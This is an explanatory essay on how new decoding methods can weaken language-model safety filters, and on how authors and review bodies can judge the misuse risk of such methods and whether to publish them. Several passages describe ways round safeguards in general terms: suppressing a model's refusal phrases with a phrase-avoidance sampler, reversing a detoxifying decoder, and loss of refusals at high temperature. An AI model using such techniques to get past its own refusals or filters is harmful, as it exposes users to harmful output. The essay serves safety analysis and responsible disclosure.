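# Ethical review and responsible release of research on text generation methods that could bypass safety filters

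## Decoding methods, safety filters and the bodies that review research

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, called the decoding method or sampler, picks one. Researchers design new decoding methods for ordinary purposes, such as making stories less repetitive or, in the case of the Antislop sampler, reducing the stock phrases that models overuse. Safety filters are the safeguards that developers add against harmful output, whether inside the model or in a separate program. Because the decoding method turns the model's probabilities into the text a reader receives, changing it may weaken a safety filter even when the change was meant only to improve the prose.

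Research of this kind is dual use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to alter a virus might ask it in the same words, so a safety system that relies only on the wording will sometimes refuse the first person or help the second. A decoding method is dual use in a broader way because it has no subject matter, and the same code runs whether the request is for a sonnet or a weapon. Nearly all general-purpose software is dual use in this sense, so a reviewer cannot judge how dangerous a method is from that label alone.

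### From scores to text

What the model produces at each step is a list of scores, one for each token. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. For a token with score s, and a setting T called the temperature, the formula is:

probability = exp(s / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 2, the scores are halved first, which moves the probabilities closer together.

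| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(Some columns add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Temperature changes how far apart the tokens' probabilities are, but not their order. As it approaches zero, A gets almost all of the probability, and the output becomes nearly the same on every run.

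The simplest decoding method then draws at random from these probabilities. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), an explanation by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are likely next words, "sugary" is not, and a random number determines which of the likely words is chosen.

Most systems also exclude the least likely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, adds up the probabilities from the largest down and keeps the smallest group whose total reaches p. Sebastian Raschka, a writer on machine learning, explains that, as usually practised, sampling still produces the highest-scoring token most often over many runs, but can produce others too. In the example above, with p at 0.9 and temperature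 1, A and B together reach 0.91, so C is excluded and its probability is shared between them, which raises them to 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2 the same p keeps all three tokens, because A and B together reach only 0.81, so changing one setting can undo the effect of the other.

More elaborate methods penalise repetition, compare several possible continuations, or go back and rewrite a passage. With any method, each chosen token becomes part of the input the model uses to compute the next list of scores, so one different choice early on can lead to a very different answer.

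### Trained refusals and classifier filters

Safety filters come in two kinds, and decoding affects them differently. One is the trained refusal, a model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests. Developers instil it during training, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, until a harmful request makes the opening words of a refusal much more probable than those of an answer. This tendency is a pattern in the model's token probabilities rather than a separate module, and the sampler draws a refusal token by token, like any other text.

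Any method that shifts probability between tokens, or excludes some tokens, therefore acts on refusals as well as on other output. This is true even if the researchers who developed it did not intend it and never tried the method on a harmful request. Refusals might become rarer, become more frequent, or change only in wording. The mechanism shows that such an effect is possible, but its size for a given method and model has to be measured.

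A classifier filter is a separate program that checks prompts or outputs and blocks some of them. Wybitul cites Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers as examples. Such a filter can act on the prompt before the model writes anything, on the partial text as the model writes, or on the finished answer. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, for example, distinguish refusals that arrive before any output from refusals that arrive mid-stream. Claude Opus 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, and developers can arrange for an older model to take over a request that these classifiers have refused, according to Anthropic's migration guide.

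A classifier of this sort takes only text as input. It has no information about which other tokens were available or how the sampler chose among them, so a new decoding method can affect it only through the wording of the output. An unusual decoding method may still reduce the classifier's accuracy by producing text unlike the examples in its training data.

Both kinds of filter make errors. They judge a request mostly by what the user has typed, which Wybitul points out can be made up. He reports that Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refuse around 0.5% of queries, and notes that a classifier is sometimes less capable than the model it checks because a larger one would slow the service down. A company that runs both kinds has some protection when one fails. A decoding method that weakens a trained refusal may therefore still produce no harmful output in a product with a working classifier,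 but a model without a classifier has no second filter to block that output.

### Decoding as a safeguard

A classifier that blocks an answer does not determine what the user should get instead. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) puts the safety check inside the decoding method. The method uses a quantity called the value, which is the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far, if the model continued as usual. The operator sets a threshold c. At each step, the method excludes every token whose value is below c and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

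In the three-token example, suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of a safe answer, and choosing A would leave only a 30% chance, while B and C would each leave more than 50%. The filter removes A, although it is the model's first choice, leaving B and C with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The arithmetic is the same as in top-p sampling, and only the test for removing a token differs.

In practice, the program draws a batch of candidate tokens from the model and accepts the first that meets the threshold. If none does, it accepts the candidate with the highest value, even though that value is below the threshold.

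Earlier methods of this family adjusted the probability of every token according to its predicted safety, and they gave no limit on how often they would alter an answer that was safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues prove such a limit. Let p be the probability that the unmodified model answers a given prompt safely. Among the answers that would have turned out safe, the share that the filter disturbs is at most:

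c / (1 − c) × the average of (1 − p) / p

where the average runs over the prompts that led to those safe answers. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 fewer than 3%. The proof follows the odds that an answer will turn out unsafe as the model writes it. For an answer that is in fact going to be safe, these odds, measured against their starting level, behave like a gambler's stake in a fair game: on average the next step leaves them where they are. A theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a stake ever grows by a large factor, and a value below c would require just that.

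This guarantee caps unnecessary interference with safe answers, but not the amount of harmful output. Einbinder and colleagues prove two weaker results about harmful output: filtering never lowers the expected safety of an answer, and after each accepted token the chance of a safe ending is at least the threshold c. With a threshold of 0.5, the second result still allows an unsafe ending up to half the time. All these proofs assume that the true value is known, whereas a real system has to use a learned estimate. To restore the cap on interference, the researchers calibrate the threshold on a separate set of prompts with safe answers.

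They tested the method on three modestly sized, downloadable models. In one set of runs, the share of harmless answers rose from 0.84 to 0.935 on the HH-RLHF collection of prompts, from 0.76 to 0.935 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 0.86 to 0.925 on BeaverTails. These gains came with permissive settings, which had target rates of 45%, 85% and 65% for disturbing safe answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both supplied the safety labels for training the value estimate and judged the final answers, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement with that judge. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a change in decoding alone can make a model's output safer.

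Watermarking is another protective use of decoding. Anthropic replaces the ordinary random number used in sampling with one that depends on a secret key and the preceding words. This leaves a statistical pattern that a holder of the key can detect in a long enough text. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that text from one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, might not carry the watermark if the request used non-default sampling settings. A watermark is not a safety filter, because it does not stop harmful output, but both can depend on how decoding is set up.

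### Open-weight models and company interfaces

How much a new decoding method matters depends on who can run it and on which model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on a machine they choose, where they can read the full list of scores at each step and replace the decoding method entirely. The download includes trained refusals, because they are part of the parameters, but it has no classifier filter unless the user installs one. Value-filtered decoding is also optional. It works from the model's internal activations, which users of open-weight models can access, so they can add it or leave it out.

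The user sends a prompt through a company's interface and receives text, and the company decides which settings the user can change. For some years these included the basic sampling settings. In 2025 Anthropic's *Release Notes* announced that the default top-p for all its models was changing from 0.999 to 0.99, and explained how to change it back. Even when users could change these settings, the range of values was limited. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page for Amazon's cloud service, gives a temperature range of 0 to 1 for Claude models, which excludes the last column of the table above.

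The newest commercial models give developers much less control over decoding. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company launched in October 2026, can also reject these settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature, top-p and the option to see token probabilities from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. Developers can turn reasoning off on some GPT-6 models and keep these settings. They can't turn it off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't adjust sampling or see token probabilities on those models.

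Once someone publishes the code for a new decoding method, anyone with suitable hardware can run it on an open-weight model the same day. It cannot run on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 unless the model's developer adds support for it. Open-weight models are therefore the most exposed to a new method, and they may have no filter except their trained refusals.

### Who may examine the research

Three sorts of body may look at a paper on decoding before it appears, and none of them exists for this purpose.

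Institutional review boards are committees that universities, hospitals and other research institutions set up to protect human subjects. Before researchers recruit anyone, a board reviews the study plan, including the risks to participants and whether their consent will be properly informed. A study that only runs prompts through a model usually has no human subjects, so it may never come before a board. If the researchers pay people to read and rate harmful outputs, a board may well review the study, but its task is to protect the raters. Harm to other people from later misuse of the method is largely outside that task.

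Conference ethics reviewers, whom a conference appoints to examine a submission's possible harms separately from its technical merit, come closer to the question. The *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, include "safety and security" among the areas of risk and describe a second round of review for papers flagged in the first. The reviewers advise the program committee and may recommend precautions. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, from ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language technology conferences, direct attention to an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. New samplers are routine in language research, so under this relative standard another one will not look abnormal unless something in the paper points to its effect on safety filters.

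Many firms require internal approval, known as company publication review, before their employees release a paper or code. The review varies in scope and may cover trade secrets, legal exposure and the firm's reputation as well as misuse. A company that develops models can have knowledge that outsiders lack, since its staff can test a method on unreleased models and on the classifiers that protect its products. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, and its authority covers only its own employees and partners. An independent developer can post a new sampler to a public code repository without review by a company, a conference or an institutional board.

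## Judging whether a decoding method could be misused

When a developer posts a sampler without review, often no one else considers how it could be misused before strangers can run it. Even when a company or conference reviews the work, the reviewers depend mostly on what the author tells them. Authors can prepare by answering five questions in order: what the method lets a user do, who could use it and with what access, what it adds to tools that are already public, whom it could harm, and whether publication would help defenders more than attackers. An author who finds at the third question that the method adds nothing to public tools can answer the last two briefly.

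"Misuse" needs a definition. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a study of dual use in natural language processing (computing that deals with human language), defines the term as the malicious reuse of research products that their makers developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes unintended side effects, such as gender bias in machine translation.

A definition of misuse that covers only malicious use misses some of the harm a decoding method can cause. Suppose a company adopts a new sampler to make its chatbot livelier, and the chatbot then becomes less likely to refuse a distressed user who asks about self-harm. Nobody has acted maliciously, but the user may still come to harm. An author should assess malicious reuse by considering what a determined person gains from the method, and separately assess accidental weakening of safeguards by considering what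 happens when ordinary people run it as recommended.

### What the method lets a user do

A description of a decoding method should cover its operation as well as its purpose. If the purpose is to make stories less repetitive, the operation might be to raise the probability of unlikely tokens, remove everything on a list, or shift probabilities according to scores from a second model. Describing the operation shows how much the user controls. A sampler with a single number to set gives the user little control over content, while one that accepts any list of phrases or any scoring model will work for whatever aim the user has.

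A method can also do harm without making a model comply with more harmful requests. Less repetitive text is as useful to someone writing fake reviews as it is to a novelist. When Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology, respondents rated text generation 3.8 out of 5 for vulnerability to misuse and associated it with crime, cyberbullying, manipulation and oppression. Only 48 people completed the survey, and some of the averages may be based on as few as three answers, so the results are more useful as a list of harms to check for than as a measure of danger.

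The author has most of the evidence for judging whether a decoding method could be misused: the code, the full range of each setting, sample outputs, and a comparison of the harmful compliance rate with and without the method. Tests at the recommended settings are enough to judge whether the method accidentally weakens safeguards, but they reveal little about malicious reuse because a malicious user has no reason to keep to those settings.

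### Who could use it, and with what access

An author can work out what access a method requires by listing what it needs at each step. A sampler that needs the full list of token scores runs on open-weight models but on few commercial interfaces. A method that only compares finished answers needs no scores, so it works through almost any interface. To find out how much skill the method takes, the author can time a colleague from another field trying to install it.

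In a position paper titled *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) compare the access and resources needed for different ways of controlling a model. (Alignment here means making AI systems behave as people intend.) Developers can filter the training data, train the model further, or intervene while it runs.

| | Filtering training data | Further training | Control while the model runs |
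|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training pipeline | Model parameters | Running system |
| Computing resources | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of effect | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Decoding belongs in the last column, although Ball and Hackemann discuss hidden instructions and classifier filters there, not samplers. If their ratings carry over, a decoding method takes few resources to misuse and is quick to alter, but its effect is shallow. A sampler doesn't change the model's knowledge and can't extract information the model lacks.

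The person who types the prompts may not control decoding. On a commercial service, the company controls it, and a government may be able to pressure the company. Authors who consider only users trying to bypass a safety filter will overlook an operator who wants to influence what millions of users read.

### What it adds to public tools

Marginal risk is the harm a publication makes possible beyond what people can already do with public knowledge and tools. An author can estimate it only by comparing what someone could do with and without the publication, and the right comparison depends on who that person is.

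Suppose an open-weight model has a harmful compliance rate of 4% at its default settings, 9% with a sampler that is already public and 10% with a new one. Someone looking for harmful output would have used the public sampler anyway, so the new method adds 1 percentage point. A company that adopts the new method for its prose, and would otherwise have kept the default settings, sees an increase of 6 points. The marginal risk is therefore low for malicious reuse and much higher for accidental weakening. Reporting only the comparison with the default overstates the risk of malicious reuse, while reporting only the comparison with the public sampler hides the risk of accidental weakening.

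The main question is whether an attacker would have the knowledge even if nobody published it, which *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) calls "counterfactual possession". With open-weight models, the attacker often would. As Ball and Hackemann note, people with access to a model's parameters can already train away much of its safety behaviour. A skilled attacker who can do this gains almost nothing from a new sampler, and someone who cannot run an open-weight model gains nothing. People who can install a package but could not have built it themselves gain the most.

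Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept the argument, sometimes made by authors, that they may as well publish an idea because another laboratory soon would. They consider instead whether people outside the scientific community who might misuse the knowledge would discover it themselves. Scientists can agree on what they publish, so the likelihood that another laboratory will publish is a poor excuse for doing so first.

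Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten successive papers each improve on the best public method by 1 point, every author can truthfully report a marginal risk of 1 point while the total rises by 10. Authors can show the total increase by comparing their method with a fixed baseline, such as the model's default settings, as well as with the latest rival.

One useful way to assess a method's marginal risk is to search public code for close equivalents and test the strongest of them on the same model and prompts. The comparison should cover more than compliance rates, since a method that only matches a public tool's rate still adds risk if it takes five minutes to set up and the older tool takes a week.

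### Whom it could harm

A usable assessment of misuse names a group of people, the text that would hurt them, and the steps by which the method would lead to that harm. A reviewer can't check a claim as vague as "Bad actors could misuse this." For example, a sampler that makes text longer and more varied might make fake reviews cheaper to produce, and small businesses might lose customers as a result.

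The checklist that Kaffee and colleagues propose covers four uses: surveillance, military applications, the oppression of people, especially marginalised groups, and deliberate manipulation such as disinformation. They also considered crime, cyberbullying and plagiarism, but left them out because the categories were too broad, overlapped with others or applied only to some fields. Researchers writing a decoding paper should add crime and plagiarism back, because fluent, varied text is useful to fraudsters and plagiarists, whereas a sampler has no obvious special use in surveillance.

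The risk can also vary by language. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that safety measures can be weaker in languages with little training data. English appeared in 97% of the 80 security papers they surveyed. A sampler that leaves English refusals intact could therefore still expose speakers of Tibetan or Swahili to harmful output, and an English-only test would miss this.

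Methods that make models safer can also be used to harm people. Ball and Hackemann argue that the techniques developers use to stop models from giving bomb-making instructions can also withhold historical facts or political opinions. They reserve the word "misuse" for uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. The strongest evidence that this already happens comes from techniques other than decoding. They cite *Financial Times* journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, presumably because an output filter had flagged it. For decoding, the danger is inferred from how the methods work. Value-filtered decoding, which removes tokens likely to lead to an unsafe answer, depends on an estimate of what is safe, and whoever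 trains that estimate can define "unsafe" to include criticism of the government.

Ball and Hackemann set out two opposing views. A libertarian might reply that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that research into such controls should stop. A sceptic might reply that governments can already ban a model they dislike, and that courts protect users in democracies. The power to ban models lowers the marginal risk of any single technique, but people can see a ban that affects them and may not notice a quietly altered answer. Ball and Hackemann do not want the research to stop, because models without safeguards also hurt people.

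Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and other groups, points out in its work on publication norms that authors are seldom trained to assess social harm. It suggests a pool of outside advisers, including security specialists, social scientists and representatives of affected communities. A small project could get some of the same benefit by showing two or three such people a one-page description of the method and asking what they would do with it.

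### Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers benefit if they can understand and apply knowledge they would not otherwise have had. Defenders benefit if publication brings more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and can reach those who need it at a reasonable cost. In computer security, disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the vendor writes a patch and users install it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research.

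When a sampler weakens a trained refusal, a company that serves its own model can decline to support the sampler, add a classifier filter, or retrain the model so that the refusal survives. Lent and colleagues note, however, that retraining may be prohibitively expensive. The developer of an open-weight model can improve the next version but cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Publication therefore helps defenders of commercial services more than defenders of open-weight models, and a sampler that needs the full list of scores runs mainly on open-weight models.

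How much a paper helps defenders also depends on what it contains. A paper that presents a sampler for creative writing and never mentions refusals gives attackers a working tool without warning defenders. If the paper also reports the sampler's measured effect on the harmful compliance rate, defenders learn which models need attention. Attackers learn this too, and Partnership on AI says that discussing harms could supply ideas for misuse. That risk seems small if the general mechanism is already public, as it is for sampling, and the paper reports the size of the effect without giving instructions for an attack.

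Even research that openly targets safety filters may offer defenders less than its authors hope. Much work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its refusals) reports a slightly higher success rate for a known type of attack against a model already known to be vulnerable. Defenders gain little from another variation on a familiar fictional scenario. Such work is more valuable when it exposes an unknown weakness in a defence that its makers claim is robust, or when it examines a new kind of system. One could reasonably object that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, and that incremental papers train people who may later find something new. These are reasons to do the research, but not to publish a ready-made attack. Authors who claim that a decoding paper "will help the community build better defences" should be able to say which defence would change, who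 would change it and what they would learn from the paper that they did not know before.

### Checklists, institutional advice and biology's rules

The five questions draw on several frameworks, none of which fits decoding without changes.

Kaffee and colleagues wrote their checklist after finding that researchers' concern about dual use did not always lead to action. In their survey, 77% of respondents considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the field as a whole may pay even less attention. Five of the checklist's eight short questions ask whether researchers have stated the intended use of their research product and whether the product can serve surveillance, military purposes, oppression or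 manipulation. The other three, on prevention, ask whether researchers have used their institution's resources, received training on misuse and obtained approval from an ethics board that reviewed the product for dual use.

Lent and colleagues object that the checklist does not help security researchers deal with harmful uses, because their answers to questions about such uses will "typically" be yes. The same objection applies to ordinary decoding papers. Any method that produces text can help produce propaganda, so an honest author will answer yes to the question about manipulation whether the sampler is harmless or dangerous. Readers also learn nothing about the method from the question about an ethics board, because sampler studies seldom go before one and the answer is usually no.

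Kaffee and colleagues describe checklists as a starting point, and the questions may still prompt an author who has never considered misuse to do so. To distinguish one decoding method from another, the questions have to cover how much easier the method makes misuse than existing tools do, rather than only whether it can be misused. The answers to these questions about marginal risk differ between methods, and an author can support them with evidence.

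Partnership on AI's white paper offers procedures rather than a list of harms, with six recommendations addressed to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The accompanying guidance treats full publication as the responsible choice in most cases and offers intermediate options, such as staged and gated release, for the rest. It also favours internal reviews that identify low-risk work quickly, so that reviewers can focus on the few projects that need scrutiny. This suits decoding research, where most new samplers are small variations on old ones. The recommendations are less useful to independent developers, who can use only the advice to individuals.

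Biology has had formal rules the longest. In 2004 a report for the US National Research Council defined "dual use research of concern" as research that, on current knowledge, could reasonably be expected to yield results that someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. An advisory board later identified seven categories of research that deserve special attention. The debate became heated after scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Publication of that work was delayed for some months, and the US government suspended funding for certain experiments until 2017.

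For language technology, this definition is more selective than the checklist because it requires both a direct route to harm and harm on a large scale. A sampler for varied prose meets neither condition. A decoding method that made a model much more likely to give information about biological weapons might meet both, but that would depend on the measured effect and on what information the model contains. Most decoding papers would fall outside the category, which is sensible, but this leaves no rule for smaller harms such as harassment.

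Rules like those in biology would be harder to enforce for language model research. American biology rules work largely through government funding, while private companies pay for much of the research on language models and a single developer can write a sampler without funding. Partnership on AI suggests that AI research might adopt risk levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but a secure laboratory can contain a virus, and nothing equivalent can contain code once it is public. The wording of biology guidance has also caused difficulty. US guidance asked scientists to consider scenarios that were highly unlikely but still credible, and researchers found such phrases hard to apply. An author given the same instruction for a sampler could justify listing no scenarios or any number of them.

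### General-purpose methods and the limits of foresight

In *Research Ethics*, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to make "a reasonable effort" to identify risks directly associated with their methods and to discuss them thoughtfully. ICML accepts that some risks may fall outside the reasonable scope of the research, particularly where people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". Authors need not address such risks comprehensively.

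There is a good case for such a limit. A decoding method can generate text on any subject, and no author can investigate them all. Without a limit, ethics statements would fill with remote possibilities, and readers would struggle to find the likely ones. Unlimited responsibility would also be unfair. Few people blame the maker of a kitchen knife for a stabbing, and researchers have even less control over what others do with a published idea. Partnership on AI acknowledges that second- and third-order effects are hard to anticipate, especially for people without training in history, politics or economics.

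Anyone who understands a sampler well enough to publish it can foresee that it might affect trained refusals, since both work through token probabilities. Kaffee and colleagues note that potential harms are often easier to identify once the product exists. Yet their respondents thought about misuse mainly while choosing a topic and while writing, and less after submission. By the time a sampler is ready to publish, its author has the code and a model to run it on, and can check an obvious risk with little effort.

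A close reading of the ICML clause resolves much of the disagreement. The clause limits authors' duty only for unforeseeable or speculative uses of general-purpose methods, and even then it excuses them only from being comprehensive. It does not exempt general-purpose methods as a class. A sampler's effect on refusals is foreseeable and not speculative, so the limit does not cover it. The limit would cover effects that are too remote to foresee, such as the sampler's possible influence on the style of political speeches ten years from now.

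The limits of foreseeable reuse are still disputed. A workable rule would include any harmful use that follows from the method's stated mechanism or that a user can achieve through a documented setting. It would exclude uses that need substantial new research or a long chain of events. Authors would then have to discuss a setting that reverses a detoxifying method, but not every project that might later build on the same mathematics.

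Ball and Hackemann worry that conference rules encourage authors to do less than this. ICML's 2026 author guidelines allow a simple standard sentence when a paper's societal implications are the well-established ones of advancing machine learning, and they believe such wording discourages reflection. Their criticism is fair when it is obvious how a method could be misused. For a minor variation on top-p sampling, reviewers would learn more from a brief statement backed by one test than from a page of general concern.

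### Openness and restraint

Openness has practical advantages for safety as well as science, because other researchers can reproduce published work, correct its errors and study how to reduce its harms. Lent and colleagues describe how computer security largely rejected secrecy as a protection because secrets are hard to keep and create false confidence. They argue that attackers will find the time to rebuild a method from a description, whereas defenders are busy and need working code. Restrictions can also hide other motives. Partnership on AI describes a company that withholds research in the name of responsibility when its real aim is to protect its intellectual property. And if only well-funded laboratories can meet the conditions for access, independent researchers cannot check those laboratories' claims.

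The first reason for restraint is that code can't be retrieved once it is published, while a delayed release can still go ahead later. Even a temporary delay can be useful. Partnership on AI observes that making a method less convenient to obtain reduces the number of people with the means and motivation to misuse it, and gives others time to prepare. Restraint is also safer when no effective defence exists, because extra attention from defenders then achieves little.

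Lent and colleagues cite the security company Rapid7, which reported in 2022 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. They take this as a reason to help slow-moving defenders by sharing information and code, but someone in favour of restraint could take the same figure as a reason to prepare the defence before disclosing anything. The right conclusion depends on whether a defence is possible and how long it would take to distribute.

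Withholding the code for a decoding method often does very little to prevent misuse, because a competent programmer can rebuild many samplers from a few equations. It also makes the results harder to check. For these samplers, the choice is whether to publish the idea at all, and if the marginal risk is low, the case for publishing is stronger than the case against. Withholding is more effective when a method depends on something expensive to reproduce, such as a trained scoring model or a carefully collected dataset. The author can then describe the method openly and decide separately whether to release that component.

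### Three decoding methods

The following cases are illustrations, not accounts of published systems, and they show how the five questions can lead to different decisions.

A sampler for varied prose gives somewhat more probability to less common words when a story has become repetitive. Its only setting controls the strength of this effect. Anyone with an open-weight model can run it, and a chatbot company could adopt it for all its users. Public samplers already increase variety, so someone looking for harmful output gains little from this one unless tests show an unusual effect. The more serious possibility is that a company adopts it for its style and unknowingly weakens its chatbot's refusals. That would put ordinary users at risk, including children and people in distress, as well as the targets of more convincing spam.

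To settle the case, the author should compare the harmful compliance rate under the new sampler with the rates under default settings and under the strongest public alternative, on more than one model. If the differences are negligible, it is reasonable to publish in full with a short report of the test. If the rate clearly rises at the recommended settings, the author should warn companies that might adopt the method and perhaps recommend a lower strength. The rise alone would not justify secrecy, because the warning would help the sampler's users more than access to the tool would help attackers.

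Some samplers steer a model away from every phrase on a list the user supplies, as the Antislop sampler does with stock expressions. The list is intended for clichés, but it can hold any phrase. A user of an open-weight model could try to suppress the phrases it uses to refuse requests, and the operator of a service could suppress the names of banned books or political movements.

It is uncertain how much a user gains by blocking a model's usual refusal phrases. The model may refuse in other words or give a confused answer, so the author has to measure the result and compare it with what the many public tools for blocking individual tokens already allow. An operator who wants to censor a topic requires a different test. Censors can already block topics with keyword filters, and Ball and Hackemann report that Chinese companies use keyword lists to filter training data. A sampler that avoids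 a phrase and carries on adds a risk of concealment, because it may produce a fluent answer with no sign that anything is missing, whereas a filter that deletes an answer leaves a visible gap. An author could examine this risk by suppressing a set of harmless factual terms and asking readers whether they notice the omission.

Publication can help defenders here, because auditors who know how phrase suppression works can look for its effects. The paper should state that the list of suppressed phrases determines what the method does, and should describe the effect on refusals in general terms. Publishing a list of clichés is fine, but a list designed to remove refusals would turn a general tool into one for that specific use, which the paper's stated purpose would not require.

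A detoxifying decoder uses a trained scoring model to estimate how toxic each possible next token would make the text, and lowers the probability of tokens with high scores. The same scoring model can generally also be used to steer text towards abuse. If the direction of steering is a documented setting, the author can't call the reverse use unforeseeable, and ICML's allowance for speculative risks does not apply.

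The method needs access to token scores, so it runs mainly on open-weight models. People who want abusive text can already write it or find a model without refusals, which limits the marginal risk. The decoder might still give them more control and volume, letting them produce fluent abuse, adjust its strength and aim it at a particular group. An author can test this by arranging protection for trained raters, then asking them to compare a small sample of reversed output with output from public tools. The likely victims are people who already face online harassment, and they are well placed to advise on how serious the added harm would be.

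Defenders gain more from this method than from a sampler for varied prose, because operators can use it to reduce toxic output and can adapt the scoring model into a classifier filter. Removing the reverse setting from the published code would prevent accidents, but a programmer could easily restore it. The scoring model is the part that takes data and effort to rebuild, so any restriction should focus on it. However, restricting it would deprive operators with little money of a useful safeguard. If reversed output is no worse in the tests than what public tools produce, the restriction is hard to justify and the author should release the whole method. If reversed output is markedly more harmful, the author can publish the method and the results while limiting access to the scoring model.

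## What it means to say a method does not target safety filters

Authors who judge a decoding method to be low-risk often say so in a single sentence. In *Antislop*, for example, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) present a sampler that steers a model away from overused phrases, and write that their methods "do not target model safety filters" and "are not intended to bypass them". A reader could take such a sentence as an account of the authors' motives, a description of the code, a report of test results, or a promise about what other people can do with the method, and each reading needs its own evidence.

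### Four claims behind one sentence

The intention claim is that the authors did not set out to weaken safety filters. The evidence for it is in the project's history rather than the software: the problem the authors started from, the prompts they used and the experiments they chose to run. Outsiders can seldom disprove the claim. It helps an ethics reviewer tell an ordinary sampler from disguised jailbreak research, but it does not establish what effects the method has.

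The design claim means that the method and its default settings are not aimed at safety filters. No component singles out refusals, and no default list, prompt or scoring model does either. Readers can check this if the code is public.

A method can weaken safety behavior that it was not designed to target. Raising the sampling temperature does not target any particular phrase, yet Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that ordinary sampling at temperature 2 preserved an average of 91.9% of the refusals that seven open-weight models gave under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Individual models ranged from about 84% to 98%. This loss does not measure harmful compliance, since some of the lost refusals may have become incoherent text and some of the refused prompts may have been harmless. But it does show that knowing what a method was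 designed to target is not enough to determine its effects.

To claim that tests found no weakening of safety filters, authors need to compare how often named models comply with harmful requests with and without the method, at stated settings. The result holds only for the models, languages and kinds of filter tested.

The resistance claim is that other people could not readily turn the method against safety filters. It is the hardest claim for an author to support, because it covers users, settings and inputs that the author will never see. Authors also need to define "readily", for example as a day's work by someone who can install a package but could not have written it. They can support the claim by asking capable people from outside the project to try seriously to misuse the method, or by showing that nothing in its structure would help such people bypass a filter.

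The structure of Howard and colleagues' method supports the claim that it does not target safety filters. Their program first makes a short trial run with greedy decoding and compares its opening with a list of phrases that begin refusals. If the trial run continues to match, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise, the program discards the trial and samples at high temperature as usual. In their experiments, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. Whatever the list contains, each output is either the model's greedy answer or an ordinary sample, so a user who tampered with the list would get nothing that greedy decoding and ordinary sampling do not already provide. Few decoding methods allow this argument, and it does not cover new software that somebody builds from the method's parts.

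A method that clearly weakens refusals at its default settings is not resistant to misuse, because a malicious user would not need to change anything. But passing a test at those settings does not establish resistance, and neither do good intentions or a harmless design. The Antislop sampler clearly illustrates this gap.

### How the Antislop sampler works

Paech and colleagues call the stock phrases that make text recognisable as machine-written "slop". They had each model write 2,000 pieces in response to creative-writing prompts from Reddit, then compared how often words and short phrases appeared there and in human writing. In Gemma 3 12B's output, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common as in human text. The most overused words and phrases go on a list to be avoided. Users can add their own phrases, or a pattern that matches any sentence of a given form, such as "It's not X,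 it's Y".

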